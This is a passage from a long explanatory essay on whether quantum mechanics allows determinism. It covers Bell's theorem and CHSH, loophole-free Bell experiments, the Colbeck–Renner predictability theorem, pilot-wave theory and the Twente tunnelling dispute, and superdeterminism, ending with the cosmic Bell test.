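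Schrödinger had doubted determinism for decades and did not mean to defend it. He wrote that evidence and logic could never prove either determinism or indeterminism impossible, and could at most make one of them "extremely inconvenient". Del Santo suspects that Schrödinger dropped the manuscript because the physicist Heinrich Pelzer had already published a similar model in 1944. The update rule looks contrived, but a contrived model is enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

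### Bell's theorem

Schrödinger's rule deals with one photon at a time. Pairs of particles are a much harder test, because quantum theory allows two particles to be *entangled*, meaning they share one quantum state and neither has a full state of its own. Suppose a source sends one atom of an entangled pair to Alice's laboratory and the other to Bob's, far away. For the kind of pair physicists usually consider, Alice and Bob always get opposite results when they point their magnets in the same direction.

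In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen used pairs like these to argue that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Once Alice has measured her atom, she can predict with certainty what Bob will find if he makes the same measurement. If nothing she does can affect his distant atom, something about that atom must already have fixed his result. Hidden variables therefore looked like the way to avoid what Einstein called "spooky action at a distance".

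In 1964 Bell worked out what happens when the magnets point in different directions. His theorem rests on three assumptions, as DeBrota and List (2026), in *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics*, present it:

- *Definite results*: each measurement result is an objective fact, and these facts have well-defined probabilities. (DeBrota and List call this "realism".)
- *Locality*: a measurement in one place does not instantly affect anything in a distant place.
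- *Measurement independence*: the choices of what to measure are not correlated with each other or with the hidden variables of the particles.

Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, list only the last two because they think mentioning "realism" misleadingly suggests a separate assumption. Neither list includes determinism.

The best-known version of the theorem is by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, and physicists call it CHSH after them. Alice chooses between two directions for her magnet, Bob chooses between two for his, and every result is +1 or −1. For a given pair of atoms, let *A* and *A′* be the results that Alice's atom would give in her first and second direction, and *B* and *B′* the results that Bob's atom would give in his. Assume for now that hidden variables fix all four numbers. By locality, *A* is the same whichever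 direction Bob chooses, and the same goes for the other three. Now consider the combination

S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′

which is the same as

S = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

If *B* and *B′* are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. Either way, *S* is +2 or −2 for every pair.

Nobody can measure all four numbers on one pair, because each atom goes through only one magnet at a time. Alice and Bob instead choose directions afresh for each pair. They average *AB* over the pairs where both chose their first direction, *AB′* over the pairs where Alice chose her first and Bob his second, and so on. Measurement independence ensures that these four groups of pairs have the same mix of hidden variables, so the four averages must combine to a number between −2 and 2.

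The limit applies to every local theory, whether or not it is deterministic. If the hidden variables fix only the probabilities, each of the four numbers becomes an average between −1 and 1. The absolute values of the two brackets then add up to twice the larger of |*B*| and |*B′*|, which is still at most 2.

Quantum theory breaks it. For these pairs, the average product of the two results is minus the cosine of the angle between the magnets. Let Alice's directions be 0 and 90 degrees and Bob's 45 and −45 degrees. Three of the four combinations are 45 degrees apart, so their averages are −0.707. The fourth, *A′B′*, is 135 degrees apart, so its average is +0.707, and *S* subtracts it:

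S = −0.707 − 0.707 − 0.707 − 0.707 = −2.83

The minus sign is unimportant, since swapping the labels +1 and −1 on one side removes it. The size, 2.83, is well above 2 and is the largest that quantum theory allows.

The same limit applies to a game in which Alice and Bob win a round if the product of their two results has the sign that moves *S* towards its quantum value. Under Bell's assumptions, they win at most 75 per cent of rounds on average, but with entangled particles they can win about 85 per cent.

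### The experiments

Physicists have been breaking Bell's limit for decades. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, highlights Alain Aspect's 1982 experiment, in which the settings changed while the photons were in flight. But the early tests had gaps that left room for local hidden variables. If the detectors miss many particles, the ones they catch may not be typical. If the two stations are too close together or too slow, a signal travelling no faster than light could carry one side's setting to the other before the results are recorded. According to *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018), a loophole-free test must close both gaps.

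Several teams have done so since 2015. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports the second run of one of these experiments, in which 237 of only 300 rounds were wins, or 79 per cent. On the most cautious analysis, the probability of doing at least that well under Bell's assumptions is about 6 per cent, so this run by itself is weak evidence. *Event-Ready Bell Test Using Entangled Atoms Simultaneously Closing Detection and Locality Loopholes* (2016) includes data from a run on 14 June 2016, in two sets of 5,000 rounds. One set had 3,788 wins and an *S* of 2.057, and the other had 3,838 wins and an *S* of 2.134. Both values of *S* have a margin of error of 0.048. The higher value is above 2 by nearly three times that margin, but the lower is above 2 by only slightly more than the margin itself.

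According to *Complete Self-Testing of a System of Remote Superconducting Qubits* (2024), experiments with light collect many rounds quickly but usually have a low *S*, while experiments with solid materials have a high *S* but few rounds. A low *S* can still be strong evidence, because the margin of error shrinks with more rounds.

A recent photon experiment had both a high *S* and many rounds. *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026) reports an *S* of 2.583, give or take 0.002, from about 1.9 million pairs detected in under half an hour. This is more than 265 standard deviations above the limit. The experiment left one gap open, because the experimenters discarded the rounds in which detectors missed a photon and had to assume that the detected photons were typical.

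Del Santo and Gisin consider the evidence as a whole conclusive "beyond any reasonable doubt". The experiments cannot fully guarantee measurement independence, although some teams have used light from distant quasars to choose the settings.

### What determinism costs

Bell's theorem shows that its assumptions cannot all be true, which doesn't rule out determinism. But keeping determinism means giving up something else, as becomes clear when Kitajima divides locality into two parts. *Parameter independence* means that, given the hidden variables, the odds of Alice's result do not depend on which direction Bob chooses to measure. *Outcome independence* means that, given the hidden variables, those odds do not depend on Bob's result.

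In a deterministic theory, the hidden variables and the settings already fix both results, so learning Bob's result cannot change the odds of Alice's, and outcome independence holds automatically. A deterministic theory with definite results and measurement independence must therefore violate parameter independence. For at least some pairs, the way Alice's atom goes must depend on how Bob has turned his magnet, however far away he is. David Bohm's pilot-wave theory of 1952 works this way. A theory can instead be both deterministic and local if it violates measurement independence, as superdeterminism does.

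Bob can't use this influence to send Alice a message. She sees half her atoms go up and half go down whatever he does, and the connection appears only when they compare their results.

The influence might travel faster than light but still at a finite speed. Del Santo and Gisin describe an experiment with entangled photons 18 kilometres apart, which found that any such influence would have to travel at least 10,000 times as fast as light. They also describe a theorem about four laboratories, two of which measure so close together in time that the influence cannot pass between them. If the influence had any finite speed, a theory that reproduced the quantum predictions wherever the influence could reach would also allow detectable signals faster than light. Nobody has yet done the four-laboratory experiment, though it seems feasible. If quantum theory correctly predicts its results, a deterministic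 theory that gives up locality needs influences with no speed limit.

None of this prevents a hidden number from having decided which way Ana's atom went.

### Whether anyone could predict better

A hidden variable might also improve predictions without determining the result. For example, extra information might have told Ana that her atom had a 75 per cent chance of going up. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argue that no such information can exist. They assume that quantum theory predicts the observed statistics correctly, that the Schrödinger equation applies to measurement at least briefly and on a small scale, and that experimenters choose their settings freely.

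Their proof uses entangled pairs and a long chain of magnet directions, each turned slightly from the one before, so that the last is almost opposite the first. Alice can measure along the odd-numbered directions and Bob along the even-numbered ones. For these pairs, results in neighbouring directions almost always agree, while results at the two ends of the chain almost always disagree.

Suppose some extra information raises the probability of +1 in Alice's first direction to 75 per cent. Bob's result in the next direction almost always agrees with hers, so its probability of +1 must also be close to 75 per cent. The same then holds for Alice's next direction, and so on down the chain. But Bob's result in the last direction almost always disagrees with Alice's in the first, so its probability must be close to 25 per cent. Both can be true only if the rare exceptions along the chain add up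 to the difference. Quantum theory puts their total at 2*N* sin²(π/4*N*), where *N* is the number of directions each person has:

| Directions each | Total of the exceptions | Best average odds that extra information could give |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 79 to 21 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 56 to 44 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 50.6 to 49.4 |

As the number of directions grows, only fifty-fifty remains.

The step from one link to the next works only if Bob's odds in a given direction are the same whichever direction Alice chooses. Colbeck and Renner derive this from their definition of a free choice, which is a choice uncorrelated with everything except events that a light signal sent at that moment could reach. If Alice's choice instantly affected Bob's atom, it would be correlated with something that light could not reach in time, so it would count as unfree even if nothing had influenced Alice. Their "free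 choice" therefore includes parameter independence, which a deterministic theory has to give up if it keeps measurement independence. Colbeck and Renner acknowledge that pilot-wave theory violates their assumption. In their defence, Bell also described free variables as having implications "only in their future light cones", meaning the events that light could reach.

The theorem has two other limits. It covers only information that somebody could access at any time, as *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) notes, so it does not apply to hidden variables that nobody can ever read. Landsman found in *On the Colbeck–Renner Theorem* (2015) that a rigorous proof also needs further technical assumptions. One is that a slight change in the quantum state only slightly changes the probabilities, even when one knows the hidden variables. Quantum mechanics meets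 these conditions, but a hidden-variable theory might not. Landsman concludes that the theorem does not show quantum mechanics to be complete.

Colbeck and Renner's theorem gives a good reason to think that nobody could have offered Ana better odds than fifty-fifty. They wrote that they had shown that "not only is the universe not deterministic", but quantum theory also sets the limit on how unpredictable it is. The first claim goes too far, because they admit in the same paper that nobody can ever rule out a deterministic universe in which free will is an illusion.

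### Seven ways out

Bell's assumption of definite results contains several ideas that people can reject separately. DeBrota and List divide it into four theses and add the usually unspoken assumption that there is more than one observer. Locality and measurement independence bring the total to seven. If the predictions of quantum mechanics are right, the seven can't all be true, but any six of them can be true together.

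| Thesis | Meaning | Views that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | No instant effects at a distance | Pilot-wave theory, collapse theories |
| Measurement independence | Choices of what to measure are uncorrelated with the particles | Superdeterminism, theories in which causes can work backwards in time |
| Measurement realism | Results are facts of some kind, with well-defined probabilities | Many worlds, some versions of the Copenhagen interpretation |
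| Non-relationalism | Facts hold outright, not relative to an observer or system | Relational quantum mechanics |
| Non-fragmentation | All the facts fit together consistently | Quantum logic |
| One world | All the facts belong to one objective world | One version of QBism, which treats quantum states as an agent's personal beliefs |
| Non-solipsism | There is more than one observer | Apparently nobody |

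Some of these placements are debatable. DeBrota and List place many worlds under measurement realism rather than "one world". They regard its branches as parts of a single, very large world, and they argue that because every result happens, no single result has a well-defined probability. Many supporters of many worlds would dispute that claim about probability, since they are trying to recover the Born rule from the interpretation.

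Determinism is not one of the seven theses, so giving it up does not solve the problem. Collapse theories add real chance to the laws but still have to give up locality, as the deterministic pilot-wave theory does.

### What physicists believe

In 2025 *Nature* surveyed researchers on how they interpret quantum mechanics. It emailed more than 15,000 whose recent papers involved the subject and also invited people at a conference. Gibney (2025) reports the 1,101 responses in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* Only a small fraction of those invited responded, so the results may not represent physicists in general.

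The Copenhagen interpretation, a loose family of views that began with Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, was the most popular, chosen by 36 per cent of respondents. On this view, a particle's properties are not fixed until someone measures them. Another 17 per cent preferred approaches that treat the quantum state as information, 15 per cent many worlds, 7 per cent pilot-wave theory, 4 per cent collapse theories, 4 per cent relational quantum mechanics and 1 per cent superdeterminism. The three options with deterministic laws, many worlds, pilot-wave theory and superdeterminism, together drew about 23 per cent. Among respondents who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory, only 20 per cent chose Copenhagen.

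Thirty-nine per cent of respondents said that action at a distance is real, although some may have meant only that a measurement instantly changes what someone knows. Three quarters expected a more complete theory to replace quantum theory eventually. Such a theory would still have to give up at least one of Bell's assumptions, because the limit of 2 follows from those assumptions without using quantum theory, and experiments have exceeded it.

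Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, a useful tool, or just the best one they knew of.

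## Pilot-wave theory, a determined future no one can predict

Pilot-wave theory, also called Bohmian mechanics after the physicist David Bohm, is a deterministic theory that reproduces the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics for atoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics*, de Broglie presented essentially the same theory at a conference in 1927, responded poorly to an objection from Wolfgang Pauli and soon gave the theory up. Bohm rediscovered it in 1952. John Bell wrote that in Bohm's papers he "saw the impossible done". He noticed that in Bohm's theory the setting of one instrument can affect the result at a distant one. He wondered whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature, and that question led him to his theorem.

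### Two laws

In pilot-wave theory every particle has an exact position at every moment, whether or not anyone looks. These positions are the theory's hidden variables. Bell thought the name absurd because people do see positions, such as that of a pointer on a dial. The complete state of the world consists of the quantum state and all the particles' positions.

The quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, always and without collapse. The particles move according to the *guidance equation*, which gives each one a velocity:

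velocity = flow of probability ÷ density of probability

Physicists can calculate the density and flow of probability at any place from the wavefunction. The density is large where a particle is likely to be, and the flow is the amount of probability that passes per second. Dividing the flow by the density gives the speed of the current, and the particle drifts with it like a cork in a river.

For a single particle without spin, this can be put another way. The wavefunction has a size and a *phase* at each place, like the length and direction of a clock hand. If the hand points the same way everywhere, the particle stands still. The more the hand turns over a given distance, the faster the particle moves. For a silver atom moving at a kilometre per second, the hand makes a full turn about every four trillionths of a metre.

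To calculate a ball's path in Newton's theory, you need its height and velocity. In pilot-wave theory, you need only the position and the wavefunction, because the wavefunction determines the velocity. The position and wavefunction at any one time determine both at all other times. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí (1992) arrive at the guidance equation in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty* by looking for the simplest law of this kind that respects the symmetries of space and time. Its simplicity and symmetry are a good reason to try it first, but they don't prove that particles obey it.

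### Ana's atom

Norsen (2013), in *The Pilot-Wave Perspective on Spin*, works out what happens to a silver atom in a Stern–Gerlach magnet. The magnet splits the wavefunction into a part that heads up and a part that heads down. While the two parts still overlap just beyond the magnet, the atom's vertical velocity is the average of theirs, weighted by the Born probabilities. For Ana's atom the odds are equal, so the average is zero and the atom flies straight on. If it started in the upper half of the beam, it leaves the overlap inside the upper part, which carries it up; if it started in the lower half, it goes down.

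If the numbers were 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0.707, atoms would drift downwards in the overlap, and only those that started in the top 36 per cent of the beam would go up, which is the same share the Born rule gives.

In pilot-wave theory, the atom always has a position, but it has no spin value before the measurement. *Distinguishing Bohmian contextuality from Kochen-Specker contextuality* (2026) describes a magnet with its poles reversed, which sends the "spin up" part of the wavefunction down and the "spin down" part up. If the odds are equal, the line between atoms that go up and atoms that go down is still in the middle. An atom from the upper half would therefore still go up, but physicists would now record its spin as "down". Because the recorded value depends on the magnet as well as the atom, pilot-wave theory is compatible with the theorem of Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker, which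 rules out giving every atom a pre-existing value for every spin measurement.

After the atom reaches the detector, the total quantum state contains both halves of the sum, Ana leaving and Ana staying. But the particles of the detector and Ana are in only one of the two arrangements. If the atom went up, they are in the one where she packs. The other half of the state still exists but contains no particles, and after decoherence it has practically no effect on her. Textbook collapse is then just a convenient way to ignore the empty half. The extra positions let physicists drop the collapse rule, which answers the complaint that they are pointless.

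So the atom's starting height determined whether Ana would leave. That height depended on how the atom came out of the furnace, which depended on where other particles had been, and so on back to the beginning of the universe. At breakfast, before anyone had looked at a detector, the laws of physics and the complete state of the world allowed only one answer about the job.

### Why nobody can use this to predict

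Ana might try to beat the odds by having a technician check which half of the beam the atom is in before it reaches the magnet. Suppose he finds it in the upper half. The check makes the atom interact with an instrument, and afterward the part of the wavefunction that guides the atom covers only the upper half of the old beam. The dividing line runs through the middle of this narrower beam, so it has moved up. Half of the atoms he finds in the upper half will go up and half will go down. The same thing will happen if he checks again more finely.

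The general principle is *quantum equilibrium*, which means that particle positions are distributed according to the Born rule. If they are distributed this way at one time, the guidance equation keeps them that way, because the particles move with the flow of probability. Dürr and colleagues use this to derive a limit on knowledge. Any knowledge of an atom is recorded in a notebook, an instrument or a brain, as an arrangement of particles outside the atom. They prove that, given the atom's wavefunction, its position is not correlated with anything in the rest of the universe. So no record, even one made with future technology, can locate the atom more precisely than the Born rule allows.

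The limit applies only to the present. Once the atom has gone up, anyone can work out that it started in the upper half, but by then it is too late to use that information for betting.

This limit is stricter than the one chaos imposes. A better instrument can extend a weather forecast, but in a pilot-wave world no instrument can improve the odds of correctly predicting what a silver atom will do. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, note that Laplace's demon could still know the particles' positions, because it would not have to interact with anything to find them out. Predictors within the world do have to interact with things to learn their positions.

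Pilot-wave theory explains well why quantum randomness persists, but less well why the universe should be in quantum equilibrium at all. Dürr and colleagues admit that it means little to give probabilities for the starting arrangement of the whole universe, since there is only one universe. They argue instead that nearly every starting arrangement leads to laboratory records that fit the Born rule. But to say "nearly every", they need a way to measure the size of a set of arrangements, and they use the Born rule itself, applied to the universe. They defend this as the only natural measure because the guidance equation preserves it. A sceptic can fairly answer that this assumes something very close to the conclusion.

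### Instant influence and relativity

When particles are entangled, the velocity of each depends on where the others are at the same moment. This is how Bob's magnet can affect Alice's distant atom. Special relativity has no universal "same moment", because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. The standard version of pilot-wave theory requires one correct answer, but quantum equilibrium prevents anyone from discovering it by experiment.

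Defenders reply, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Bell's theorem implies theories with chance must also be nonlocal, provided that measurements have single, definite results. This is a good answer to the charge that Bohm introduced action at a distance unnecessarily, but a weaker one to the objection from relativity, because Bell's theorem does not by itself require a universal present. A theory with chance can keep parameter independence and give up outcome independence, which many philosophers find easier to reconcile with relativity. Dürr and colleagues call their analysis "fundamentally nonrelativistic" and acknowledge that a relativistic version may need new concepts.

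### Particles that come and go

The two laws cover a fixed number of particles that move much more slowly than light. The Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, is a quantum field theory, in which particles can appear and disappear. The philosopher David Wallace objects that nobody has produced an adequate pilot-wave version of it. Many of the major successes of quantum physics depend on field theory, including the calculation of how air scatters sunlight to make the sky blue. Wallace therefore denies that pilot-wave theory matches quantum physics as a whole.

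Dürr and colleagues would answer that their reasoning depends only on general features of quantum theory, and that the basic things in the world could be fields instead of particles. That makes an extension plausible, but it doesn't provide one that yields the Standard Model's predictions.

In 1984 Bell proposed a way to extend pilot-wave theory to field theory, but his version is random. He replaced continuous space with a grid of points and took the hidden variables to be the number of particles such as electrons at each point. Whole numbers can't change smoothly, so they have to jump, and the quantum state gives only the probability of each jump. Bell did not welcome the randomness and suspected that it would disappear as the grid became infinitely fine. If he was wrong, this kind of pilot-wave theory would leave the future undetermined.

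### The tunnelling experiment

In 2025 Violetta Sharoglazova, Jan Klaers and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands published an experiment in *Nature* that they said challenges Bohmian mechanics. They used photons between two mirrors, where photons behave like particles with mass as they travel sideways. The photons move along a channel to an energy step too high for them. They turn back, as a ball would, but their wavefunction extends a short way into the step and fades with depth, so some photons show up inside it.

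A second channel begins at the step and runs alongside the first. Photons leak into it at a known rate, and the experimenters used this leak as a clock, since a slow photon has more time to leak over each micrometre than a fast one. Over short distances the share of photons in the second channel is about

(*Jx*/*v*)²

where *J* is the leak rate, *x* the distance and *v* the speed. If the share is 1 per cent at some distance, for example, *Jx*/*v* is 0.1 there, and the speed is ten times *Jx*.

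When the photons had enough energy to pass over the step, the speed from this clock agreed with the guidance equation. When they didn't, the clock gave speeds of around 2,000 kilometres per second, while the guidance equation gave almost zero. In a steady state, the phase of the wavefunction inside the step is the same everywhere in each channel, so under the guidance equation the particles should stand still.

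The abstract of Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025), *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"*, reads in full: "No, it does not." They point out that the experimenters inferred the speeds from the photons' positions, and that pilot-wave theory predicts the same distribution of positions as ordinary quantum mechanics. They add that the state was not perfectly steady, because light escapes through the mirrors, which is how the experimenters photographed it. They estimate that this leakage gives the photons a guidance velocity of about 30 kilometres per second, still far too low to match the clock.

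Beck, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region*, argue that the clock stops working inside the step. The wavefunction there combines two patterns. In one, the waves in the two channels rise and fall together, and in the other they are opposite. At the entrance the patterns cancel in the second channel, so it is empty. The opposite pattern fades faster with depth, so the cancellation becomes less complete and the second channel's share rises towards one half. This rise with depth would occur even if nothing moved. For photons that can pass over the step, the share does change with time as they travel, which is why the clock works there. Beck and colleagues estimate the true guidance speed in one run at about 0.24 kilometres per second, compared with 1,800 from the clock.

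The experimenters replied in Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025), *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, which they have since revised to address this argument. They accept that pilot-wave theory predicts the positions correctly, but say they are testing whether the guidance equation describes the motion. They note that the short-distance formula is the same above and below the step. They also reject the figure of 0.24, which comes from treating the 26-nanosecond laser pulse as a travelling wave packet. Such a packet would be about 5 centimetres long, far longer than the 1.4-millimetre channel.

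They may be right about the pulse, but the shared formula doesn't justify using the second channel as a clock. It shows that the channel fills up with distance in the same way in both cases, which nobody disputes, but not that the passage of time is the reason in both. Aephraim Steinberg, an experimental physicist who was not persuaded that the experiment refutes the theory, told Physics World in *New experiment challenges Bohmian quantum mechanics* that a question such as how long a particle spends in a region can have several answers in quantum mechanics.

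Klaers and colleagues also point out that the Schrödinger equation does not dictate the guidance equation, and that other laws of motion would produce the same distribution of positions. They illustrate this with a model, not meant as a complete theory, in which particles inside the step move in both directions at the high speed, so that the two flows cancel. Whether a particle enters the step, and how far in it turns back, is random. Particles can therefore have exact positions and continuous paths in a world that isn't deterministic, and measuring their positions cannot show whether the law that moves them is deterministic.

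## Superdeterminism and the experimenter's choices

Pilot-wave theory keeps determinism by allowing instant influences between distant places. *Superdeterminism* keeps both determinism and locality, and gives up measurement independence instead. On this view, the hidden variables of a pair of particles are correlated with the directions in which Alice and Bob will measure them. If λ stands for the hidden variables, *a* for Alice's setting and *b* for Bob's, then

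ρ(λ | a, b) ≠ ρ(λ)

The right-hand side is how often each λ occurs among all the pairs. The left-hand side is how often it occurs among the pairs that Alice and Bob measure with settings *a* and *b*. Bell's theorem requires the two to be equal, because otherwise the four averages in *S* would come from different mixes of pairs.

### How a small correlation beats Bell's limit

Suppose each pair leaves the source with a plan that fixes the result for both of Alice's directions (A and A′) and both of Bob's (B and B′). Each atom carries its own half of the plan, so nothing has to travel between them. Swap the labels on one side to remove the minus sign from the quantum result. Alice and Bob then win a round if their results are equal, except when they choose A′ and B′, where the results must differ. No plan wins with all four combinations, but each of these four loses with only one:

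| Plan | A | A′ | B | B′ | Loses with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | A′ and B′ |
| 2 | + | − | + | + | A′ and B |
| 3 | + | + | + | − | A and B′ |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | A and B |

If every combination of settings meets each plan a quarter of the time, Alice and Bob win 75 per cent of rounds and *S* is 2. Now let the mix of plans depend on the settings:

| Settings | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Rounds won |
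|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 14.6% | 85.4% |
| A, B′ | 28.5% | 28.5% | 14.6% | 28.5% | 85.4% |
| A′, B | 28.5% | 14.6% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 85.4% |
| A′, B′ | 14.6% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 85.4% |

Winning about 85.4 per cent and losing about 14.6 per cent makes each average 0.707 in size, so *S* is 2.83, the value quantum theory predicts. If half the pairs carry their plan with every sign reversed, Alice and Bob each see plus and minus equally often.

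If the experimenters use the four combinations of settings equally often, each plan still makes up a quarter of all pairs. Someone who could read a pair's plan in advance would guess the settings correctly 28.5 per cent of the time instead of 25, so the correlation is slight.

It could also be stronger. *The Bell Experiment, Monadically* (2026) treats superdeterminism as a program in which the code that draws λ has access to the settings, and points out that such a program can produce correlations stronger than quantum theory allows. In the table, if the losing plan never turned up, Alice and Bob would win every round and *S* would be 4. So denying measurement independence doesn't by itself predict 2.83. A superdeterministic theory also needs a law that explains why the mix shifts by this much and no more.

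### Why ordinary determinism is not enough

Suppose the source is a clockwork machine that issues one plan per round, in the repeating order 1, 2, 3, 4. A second clockwork machine sets the magnets and moves to the next combination every four rounds. Nothing here happens by chance, yet in every sixteen rounds each combination is paired with each plan exactly once, and *S* is 2. *S* could exceed Bell's limit only if the second machine ran in step with the first. For example, if it changed the settings every round and started from the right combination, no plan would ever be paired with the combination it loses with.

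Determinism therefore allows the correlation but doesn't require it. Bell, who coined the word "superdeterministic", expected any serious deterministic theory to contain enough chaos to make the settings "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand". He added that he had no theorem to prove this.

Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, define a superdeterministic world as one where even the best sampling methods systematically give unrepresentative samples of certain things, such as entangled pairs. By contrast, better sampling can correct an ordinary polling mistake. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million American voters and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won easily. The magazine had effectively polled only wealthy people, and a better sample would have avoided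 the error.

Waegell and McQueen describe three ways this could happen. The universe might have started in a very special state, the laws might forbid certain combinations of settings and particles, or the results so far might be an enormous fluke. They illustrate the second with a goblin that reads each pair's plan and tampers with the experimenters' brains or random number generators so that nobody chooses the losing combination. Because the goblin could be acting on free will that no law determines, a superdeterministic world need not be deterministic, despite the name. Most supporters do want determinism, and Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, include it in their definition because they see little point in the idea without it.

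*On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality* (Waegell, 2026) sets a standard for showing that a theory is *not* superdeterministic. For every λ that might occur, the theory must give a believable result for every setting the experimenters might have chosen. Two things can be independent in this sense even if the world is deterministic and they have common causes. Waegell thinks defenders of pilot-wave theory still have to show that it meets the standard, because its wavefunction entangles the particles with everything else, including the devices that determine the settings.

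### The case for it

Hossenfelder and Palmer are motivated mainly by the measurement problem. The Schrödinger equation is linear, but collapse is not. They point out that in classical physics, the equation for how a probability distribution changes over time is also linear, even when the underlying motion is chaotic and nonlinear. The Schrödinger equation looks very similar when written in the same form. They take this as a strong hint that quantum theory gives the statistics of an undiscovered deterministic system. The resemblance is a reason to look for such a system, but similar equations can describe different kinds of things.

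Hossenfelder and Palmer's other motive is relativity. Einstein's theory of gravity has no action at a distance, and a theory that gives up measurement independence needs none either. They think the hidden variables, λ, may be spread over a large part of the universe rather than contained in the particle. In a deterministic world, the facts that determine whether a newborn baby will ever climb Mount Everest are spread out in this way, while her blood type is a fact about the baby.

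The Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who won a Nobel Prize for work on particle physics, has proposed that the world is fundamentally a *cellular automaton*, a set of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Kitajima notes that 't Hooft acknowledges his model is highly speculative, and that Sandro Donadi and Hossenfelder acknowledge the same about theirs. Neither model makes new predictions, but Hossenfelder expects evidence to emerge eventually. She told Scientific American that it will become obvious that measurement outcomes are "much more predictable than quantum mechanics says". Such predictability would contradict Colbeck and Renner's fifty-fifty limit, but their proof assumes that choices are free in a sense that superdeterminists reject.

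### Conspiracies and mice

Bell imagined a machine that sets a magnet according to whether the millionth digit of some number is odd or even. It is hard to believe that this digit has anything to do with the particles, but in a superdeterministic world such digits must be correlated with the particles' properties in experiment after experiment, as though arranged to fool physicists.

Hossenfelder and Palmer reply that the objection assumes two worlds differing only in the millionth digit are close to each other and both possible, when the laws might rule one of them out. In Palmer's *invariant set theory*, for example, the possible states of the universe form a fractal, a pattern with gaps at every scale, so a tiny change to a possible state can produce an impossible one. They also argue that a starting state is objectionable only if describing it takes as much information as describing the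 results it is meant to explain. If a short rule specifies it, the theory still explains something.

One model already has a short rule for the starting state. Gerardo Ciepielewski, Elias Okon and Daniel Sudarsky imagine a world in which every point of space contains its own complete pilot-wave universe. If all these universes start out identical, the model is local and reproduces the quantum predictions. The starting state can therefore be simple, but the model requires infinitely many hidden universes, and the three don't consider it a serious competitor to the usual interpretations.

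Waegell and McQueen still call superdeterminism conspiratorial, because it implies that experience systematically misleads experimenters. Waegell compares it to dividing a shuffled pack of cards into two face-down piles and finding every red card in one and every black card in the other. Anyone would reject that way of dividing the pack. In a superdeterministic world, a method of dividing things can sort them by properties that nobody can see, so nobody has a reason to reject it.

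Superdeterminism also limits Alice in a way that ordinary determinism doesn't. Suppose she measures a pair along A. In an ordinary deterministic world, she could have measured the same pair along A′ if she had wanted to. In many superdeterministic models, she would have received a different pair if she had wanted to use A′.

The other main objection is that superdeterminism would undermine experiments in general. The philosopher Tim Maudlin compares its supporters to a tobacco industry spokesman. When scientists divide mice at random and the mice exposed to smoke get cancer, the spokesman insists that the coin flips somehow put all the cancer-prone mice in the smoke group. If scientists accepted that excuse, no experiment could establish anything.

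Hossenfelder and Palmer answer that random sampling has proved reliable for mice, but that this doesn't show it is reliable for entangled particles. Waegell and McQueen agree it is consistent to say that the same coin flips could divide mice fairly in a drug trial and choose unrepresentative settings in a Bell test. But they want supporters of superdeterminism to explain why the two cases differ. They report that the philosopher Eddy Chen considered whether decoherence could explain the difference and concluded that it couldn't.

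Some supporters say that λ belongs to a future "theory of everything", and so is unlike anything that affects mice. Cafiero, Molinari and Hance (2026), in *The Burden of Fundamentality*, object that this defence assumes the theory is fundamental, which its supporters ought to demonstrate. That seems fair. Nobody has shown that superdeterminism is impossible, but its supporters ask physicists to make an exception to a principle that works everywhere else, and they cannot yet derive the exception from a law. Waegell and McQueen call the programme "pre-scientific", which allows that someone may still find such a law.

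### Influence from the future

Another way to give up measurement independence is to let causes work backwards in time. Cafiero and colleagues distinguish this from superdeterminism by the direction of the influence. In superdeterminism the hidden variables constrain the settings, while with backward causation the settings constrain the hidden variables.

In 1976 the French physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard proposed that the influence zigzags from the source to Alice's measurement, back in time to the source, and then forward to Bob. Bob's atom therefore leaves the source already matched to what Alice will do. Waegell and McQueen argue that this needn't violate measurement independence. In the order of causes, Alice chooses before Bob's atom has acquired its matching state, so she can choose freely. In their version her result is also a matter of chance, so the theory isn't deterministic.

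Hossenfelder and Palmer make a less sharp distinction. In a deterministic theory, the earlier and later states each fix the other. Hossenfelder and Palmer allow a superdeterministic model to use the future measurement setting as an input to its calculations, but they deny that information travels backwards in time in any of these models.

### Starlight, quasars and a video game

Experimenters can limit how recently something in the past could have arranged a correlation between the settings and the particles. In Vienna in April 2016, Handsteiner, Friedman and colleagues (*Cosmic Bell Test*, 2016) used light from stars in the Milky Way to choose the settings while the entangled particles were in flight. A red photon from a star selected one setting and a blue photon the other. The nearest star in each run was about 600 light-years away, so unless the photons' colours changed on the way, any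 such cause must have acted at least about 600 years ago.

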